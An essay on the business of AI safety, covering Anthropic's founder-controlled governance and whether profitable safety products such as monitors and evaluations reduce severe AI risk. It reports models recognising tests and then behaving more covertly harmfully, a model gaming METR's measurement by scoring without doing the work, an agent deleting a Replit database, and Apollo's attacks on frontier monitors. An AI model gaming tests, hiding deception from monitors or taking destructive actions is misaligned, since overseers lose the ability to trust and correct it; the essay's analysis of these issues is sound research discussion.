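Anthropic's seven founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the total votes from personal holdings. Together they have about 61% of the votes, although they own less than a quarter of the class of shares on sale to the public.

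That makes it very hard for ordinary investors to take over. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic warned them in its filing that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its PBC status could lead some investors to value the shares less. If so, the discount was small enough for Anthropic to expect the $1.5 trillion valuation, which The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says would make it the world's most valuable PBC.

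The structure offers less protection if the founders put growth first. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee, and the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust hasn't faced a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI in 2023. If it ever opposes the founders over a profitable but dangerous model, it will need directors willing to resist employees and investors whose wealth depends on the share price.

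## Whether profitable safety work reduces severe AI risk

A public benefit charter or a mission director can help hold a company to its safety aims, but that achieves little unless its products make severe accidents less likely. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argues that some products can reduce that risk and still make a profit. By AGI he means AI that can run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer, and he is less confident about systems far beyond that level. He was turning Apollo into a company at the time, which gave him a commercial reason to favor this conclusion, but he also explains fairly precisely how he could be wrong.

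### The argument, premise by premise

Hobbhahn first assumes that customers' reasons for buying safety products overlap enough with the reasons for preventing an extreme accident. He thinks the overlap has grown since late 2024, when researchers began to see mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that pretend to share their developer's aims. Ordinary users have seen some of these failures too. He cites an AI agent that deleted a database on Replit, a service for building software. A company that has lost a database wants to know what its agents are doing, and so does a developer that fears an agent might sabotage its research.

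The next premise is that what a company learns from today's customers will transfer to more capable systems. Hobbhahn calls this "a very load-bearing assumption" and thinks almost the whole question depends on it. It requires future systems to resemble present ones, and he expects AI that automates research to come from larger models and longer training, without a fundamentally new approach. It also requires solutions to common problems to help with rare ones. That is plausible for a good interpretability tool or monitor, which a company could adapt to many kinds of failure, and for access controls, since a rule that stops a dishonest employee from opening a file can also stop a misaligned model.

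Hobbhahn's third premise is that automated safety work needs a lot of capital. He expected that by 2026 or 2027 an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for software that designs, runs and improves safety tests. Donors could pay for some of this, but he guesses that venture investors usually move much faster.

Finally, Hobbhahn argues that purely commercial founders would start too late. A business can wait until customers complain about a problem, but a company that wants to prevent a catastrophe has to start before the first one. Most of the people who understand these risks best work at nonprofits or frontier developers, and he thinks a company without such people would struggle to build good tools.

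He excludes almost all theory from this argument, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, because a company doing such work would have to switch to different research to find customers. He also excludes most governance research, apart from some consulting. Other useful research could support a small consultancy but not a business that investors would back. He suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration, then treat the money as an investment if the founders have found a product and as a donation otherwise.

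The premises about capital and timing are the easiest to compare with events. METR's $71 million in donor commitments is several times the bottom of Hobbhahn's range but less than the top, so whether the work needs investors depends on how much computing it can use.

Commercial founders started selling to deployers early. Paladin Capital Group, a venture firm, invested in the guardrail company CalypsoAI about three years before the start-up's $23 million funding round, because it expected companies and governments to need AI security. A mission-driven founder who starts another guardrail company may therefore change little. Hobbhahn's point is stronger for scheming, since few businesses were probably asking for research on it when Apollo started in 2023.

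### Do today's tools work on later models?

Some of the best evidence against easy transfer comes from Apollo itself. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn reported that models increasingly noticed when they were being tested, with the rate rising from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers removed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, so a model that recognises a test may look safer than it is.

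In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made the study of how scheming arises during training its first research priority. It made evaluations its second because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. According to its summary of his testimony, Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

METR had similar trouble in June 2026, when it tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. The model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that the estimates ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, and that METR dismissed the result as meaningless.

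These failures count against some products more than others. A spending limit works whether or not the agent knows that someone is watching, but a test of an agent's honesty may stop working once the agent recognises the test. Monitors fall in between, because an agent has to act to do damage but may be able to disguise what it is doing.

Apollo's monitoring work offers limited evidence that the same research can serve both markets. One group studies monitors, and another turns the results into Watcher and passes back what it learns from customers. Apollo also attacked the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own coding agents. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports that the company is working with OpenAI to reduce the vulnerabilities it found. A weakness in a frontier developer's monitor is more relevant to severe risk than a weakness in an online shop's, but the attacks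 didn't show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitor would catch a much more capable model that was trying to hide.

A more basic limitation of customer feedback is that customers can't report deception they never discover. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an agent's careless mistakes and 20% of its deliberate deception. Customers would complain about missed mistakes, such as deleted files, so after a year of improvements the monitor might catch 97% of mistakes but still only 20% of deception, and its customers would be delighted. To catch more deception, the seller would need researchers who deliberately build deceptive agents. Sales could fund those researchers, but they couldn't use customer complaints to judge whether they were succeeding.

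### Revenue as a test of usefulness

Two writers for BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, make a broader case for companies. They regard revenue as a reality check that grant-funded work lacks, because researchers can spend years satisfying donors and one another without producing anything that others use, whereas a company soon notices if nobody is buying. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes their summary: "if your product is being bought, people want it".

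They also think products spread safety further than papers do. An executive who has never worried about AI taking over can still approve buying an AI monitor. Governments can also require companies to use a safeguard once it is on the market.

The writers disclose an interest in the answer. One helped start BlueDot's incubator for founders. The other had gone through it, helped run later rounds and was building an AI safety company.

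Revenue is good evidence that a product is worth its price to the buyer, but little evidence that it benefits anyone else. In the invented example of a $2 million test worth $51 million to society, the developer refused to buy, so the test would have failed by BlueDot's measure. An evaluator that dropped the test to sell something popular would have succeeded by the same measure while making the world less safe.

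The argument about distribution is stronger, because one product can contain several checks. A company that buys a monitor to stop agents from leaking passwords might also get a check for attempts to disable oversight. The seller needs a reason to keep that second check working when no customer asks about it, and a founder's motives could provide one.

### Harms that customers don't feel

Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, accepts that companies can raise more money but thinks for-profits "massively distort your incentives". Customers mostly want a product that improves their own lives immediately, so a company could move quickly in a direction that does nothing to reduce severe risk. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* describes large markets for important safety work as hard to identify outside cybersecurity and evaluations. Its author's organisation,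 Coordinal Research, was leaning towards nonprofit status at the time.

The usual reply is that law can make companies bear the cost of harms they now pass on to others. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives the examples of Character.AI, which announced new safety features after wrongful death lawsuits, and xAI, which restricted image generation after California opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people. Legal pressure appears to have worked in both cases, but it came after people had been hurt, and after a catastrophe it might be too late to correct the mistake.

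Liability that a developer expects in advance would do more. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Akshaya Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Even if Congress adopted his proposal, developers would still be unable to pay the full damages from the largest disasters, so the reply is weakest for those cases.

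### Safer products and faster deployment

Safety tools can also increase the use of AI. When the venture firm Lightspeed invested in the testing company Patronus AI, its *Building With Patronus AI* (2023) described language models' failures as "problematic roadblocks for enterprise adoption". Removing those roadblocks helps customers but can raise the total risk. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the expected number of failures is ten. If a monitor halves that chance and companies respond by using 3,000 agents, the expected number rises to 15.

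Developers might also use outside safety work to justify going faster. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that developers can use such research to look careful, avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. Some critics go further and see AI's everyday mistakes as useful because they slow its adoption. If companies fix the ones that irritate customers, investment and deployment could speed up while the dangerous problems remain unsolved.

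Supporters reply that developers would race for money and in the name of national security with or without better safety tools. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* adds that far more researchers work on capabilities than on alignment, so a safety start-up's accidental contribution to capabilities would be negligible. It cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

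The post comes from a consultancy that was looking for founders and investors, and the researchers were judging a rule that could have restricted their own work, so the survey is weak evidence about the size of the spillover. The claim that developers would race anyway is more convincing, but it doesn't address the worry about deployment, because deployers buy these tools so that they can use more AI.

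### Secrets and staff

A company profits from knowing things its rivals don't. If a red-teaming company discovers an attack that works on five developers' models, it can sell the finding to one of them while the other four stay vulnerable. Publishing it would help all five, but it would also help attackers and the red-teaming company's competitors.

BlueDot's writers reply that much of this research wouldn't exist without the company, so the alternative to secret research is often no research. Some secrecy also protects the public. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators need to keep some tests private so that the results stay meaningful. This justifies withholding the test questions, but not the failures the tests reveal.

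Apollo has continued to publish since it became a company. Its 2026 publications include a comparison of 16 models as monitors and the lessons from its work with Anthropic. Nonprofits face secrecy too. METR and Redwood Research agreed to give OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a summary. An evaluator's access agreements may therefore affect what it publishes as much as its legal form does.

The objection about staff is that companies may draw people away from work that has no customers. The field loses work on a neglected problem if ten researchers leave a theory group to build guardrails that other companies already sell, but it gains if a safety company's shares attract ten engineers who would otherwise have worked in online advertising. BlueDot assumes that companies mostly bring in new people and money, but gives no figures on where their staff came from.

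Nonprofit jobs aren't secure either. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* notes that the FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. But a theory group that loses its main donor can't replace that money by selling its research, so profitable companies help it only if they or their founders later become donors.

### What happened to companies that sold safety tests

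Companies that sell safety evaluations can drift from their mission by selling training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent practises tasks and software scores the results. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* explains that an environment made for evaluation can also train a model. An evaluator can therefore sell almost the same product for training, which developers may value much more.

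Investors are interested in that purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune, which builds such environments, raised $43 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune put the market for this kind of training at roughly $11.6 billion, about twice New Market Pitch's estimate for AI safety. Both figures are uncertain, as market estimates usually are, but they suggest that an evaluator's investors might want it to move toward training.

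Patronus AI is the clearest example of a company moving from testing models to helping train them. When it launched in 2023, it offered to score models on hallucinations and safety and to generate adversarial tests. In *Introducing Generative Simulators*, the company describes environments for training agents and says it wants "to advance AGI". It also claims that training teams at all the major developers now use FinanceBench, its test of questions about company accounts, as a training environment.

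The change seems to have helped the business. Patronus raised $50 million in June 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026) quotes an investor's claim that revenue had grown 15-fold in a year. The investor also said that virtually every major AI laboratory used its environments. But Patronus started out helping businesses use AI reliably, and it doesn't seem to have promised to prevent catastrophes. Its history is therefore clearer evidence that the training market attracts companies than that companies abandon a safety mission.

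Haize Labs is a more ambiguous case. A participant in the *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* discussion praised Haize and Gray Swan for making models harder to jailbreak. In one job advertisement, Haize Labs called making AI "safe, reliable, and production-ready" the hardest problem in the field and named OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. In another, it sought a researcher to turn companies into training environments and "push the pareto frontier of model capabilities". Neither advertisement has a clear date, so they don't prove that one aim replaced the other.

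Other evidence suggests that Haize's business is changing. In August 2026, the conference organiser AI Engineer described Haize's work as building and testing agents for specific business tasks. Beacon bought Haize the following month to make AI more reliable across its own portfolio, according to *Haize Labs*, a profile on the recruitment site Simplify. If Beacon stops selling Haize's services to other companies, frontier developers will have one fewer red-teaming company to hire.

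Apollo has so far resisted the most obvious commercial temptations, making several choices that do not look like the quickest way to increase Watcher's sales. Four months after it became a company, it was emphasizing fundamental research more and preparing to open a Washington office for its governance team, although Hobbhahn doubts that governance work can support a product. In October 2026, it announced that it would focus less on attacking developers' monitors from outside and more on embedded evaluations.

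The record, though, consists of less than a year of Apollo's own announcements. Investors funded its product team only recently and may not yet expect returns. Apollo planned to start with the companies furthest ahead in building or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. Hobbhahn himself warns that this second step can lead a company to customers whose problems have little to do with severe risk. He also worries about motivated reasoning, because a founder can defend almost any profitable detour as a way to fund safety later.

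A reader of Hobbhahn's essay argued that founders should first build whatever sells, then use the money and staff for a second product that does more for safety. BlueDot adds that drifting from the original plan can be an improvement if that plan was poor. Both points are reasonable, but by the time a company can afford the second product, it may have employees, investors and customers who came because of the first.

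Patronus, Haize and Apollo are too few to show how often companies drift away from work on extreme risk, and only Apollo clearly began with the purpose of reducing it. Vals AI moved toward such work when it added tests of cyber attacks to a business built on testing professional tasks. The public record is also uneven, because companies announce new products but rarely disclose the research they have stopped.

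### Anthropic, the disputed case

People on both sides of the argument cite Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 as a safety-focused company. In the discussion that praised Haize, one participant first claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then limited the claim to companies building general frontier models. Another called Anthropic a debatable case because it kept up with the most capable models but also invested substantially in alignment.

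Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic has come from its own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was correct. Anthropic replied that it would keep testing aggressively for dangerous capabilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases.

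AI companies face clear commercial pressure. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reported in *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus showed a loss of $8.06 billion the previous year. OhmyNews also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI released new products less than two weeks after their chief executives had called for slower progress. Those calls may still have been sincere, since each company might want to slow down only if its rivals did too. But the releases show how hard it is for a company with large losses to slow down first.

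Anthropic's defenders point to times when it accepted a cost. A commenter on *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* praised it for refusing a US government demand to remove safeguards, with a $200 million contract at stake. The commenter also approved of its giving a few trusted partners early access to its Mythos model so they could fix security holes before attackers found them. The contract was worth about 2.5% of the reported annual loss. Refusing the demand is evidence of restraint, but forgoing a flagship model would be a far more expensive test of that restraint.

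In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz judged in October that Anthropic put considerable effort into safety culture and that this showed in its technical staff. But he thought that even there people badly underestimated the problem. His assessment fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Without it, other developers might have hired the same researchers and raised the same money, or the most advanced models might have arrived later.

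Anthropic is also an imperfect guide to companies that sell monitors or tests, because it earns money from the models themselves and needs to stay near the frontier to keep its customers. Apollo can sell Watcher without building a more powerful model, so it avoids that pressure, but it still has an incentive to move towards training environments.

### One more company and the whole market

A founder needs to know what would happen if she did something else. If her guardrail company wins 1,000 customers, but 900 of them would otherwise have bought a similar guardrail from a rival, it has added protection for 100 customers, plus any improvement it offers the other 900. An evaluation company that can test for scheming when almost nobody else can may add much more with a single contract.

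BlueDot thinks founders often underestimate this effect, because profitable gaps in a market can stay open for years. It argues that starting a necessary company even six months earlier could matter, most of all if a dangerous system arrived during those six months and the company had already built something that worked on it.

The same kind of arithmetic applies to spillover. If, for illustration, 1,000 people work on safety and 100,000 on capabilities, a start-up with 20 researchers whose work helps both equally would add the equivalent of ten people to each. That would increase the safety effort by 1% and the capabilities effort by 0.01%, which supports the claim that the start-up's harm is negligible.

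The calculation changes if every developer adopts the start-up's tool. Making all 100,000 capabilities researchers 1% more productive would be equivalent to adding 1,000 researchers. Wide adoption would increase a product's side effects as well as its benefits, even if the company selling it is small. Founders who rely on BlueDot's argument about distribution therefore have to examine the side effects their product would have at that scale.

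| Type of work | One more company | The whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for deployers | Adds little where rivals sell the same thing | Prevents ordinary failures but encourages wider use of AI |
| Tests for severe risks | Can add a lot where few people have the skills | Makes legal requirements practical, but lets developers shop for lenient tests |
| Training environments | Adds little unless most developers use them | Could speed up capabilities considerably |
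| Theory and governance | May lose a few researchers | May lose a generation of them if pay differs greatly |

The two scales can give different answers about tests for severe risks. The European code of practice accepts a developer's excuse for not using an outside evaluator if it couldn't find a capable one. Once a few capable evaluators exist, that excuse is gone. A twentieth evaluator adds nothing on that point, and it gives developers one more place to look for a lenient report.

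Some benefits also require a market rather than a single contract with one cooperative developer. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators could apply their expertise on scheming to several developers at once, but only if such assessments become normal.

A larger industry would also have political influence. Companies that sell audits have already asked for stricter rules, partly because those rules would bring them customers. Developers could argue that regulation is unnecessary because they already buy safety products voluntarily. Lawmakers' response to these arguments could affect severe risk more than any one seller's products, and an individual founder has little control over that response.
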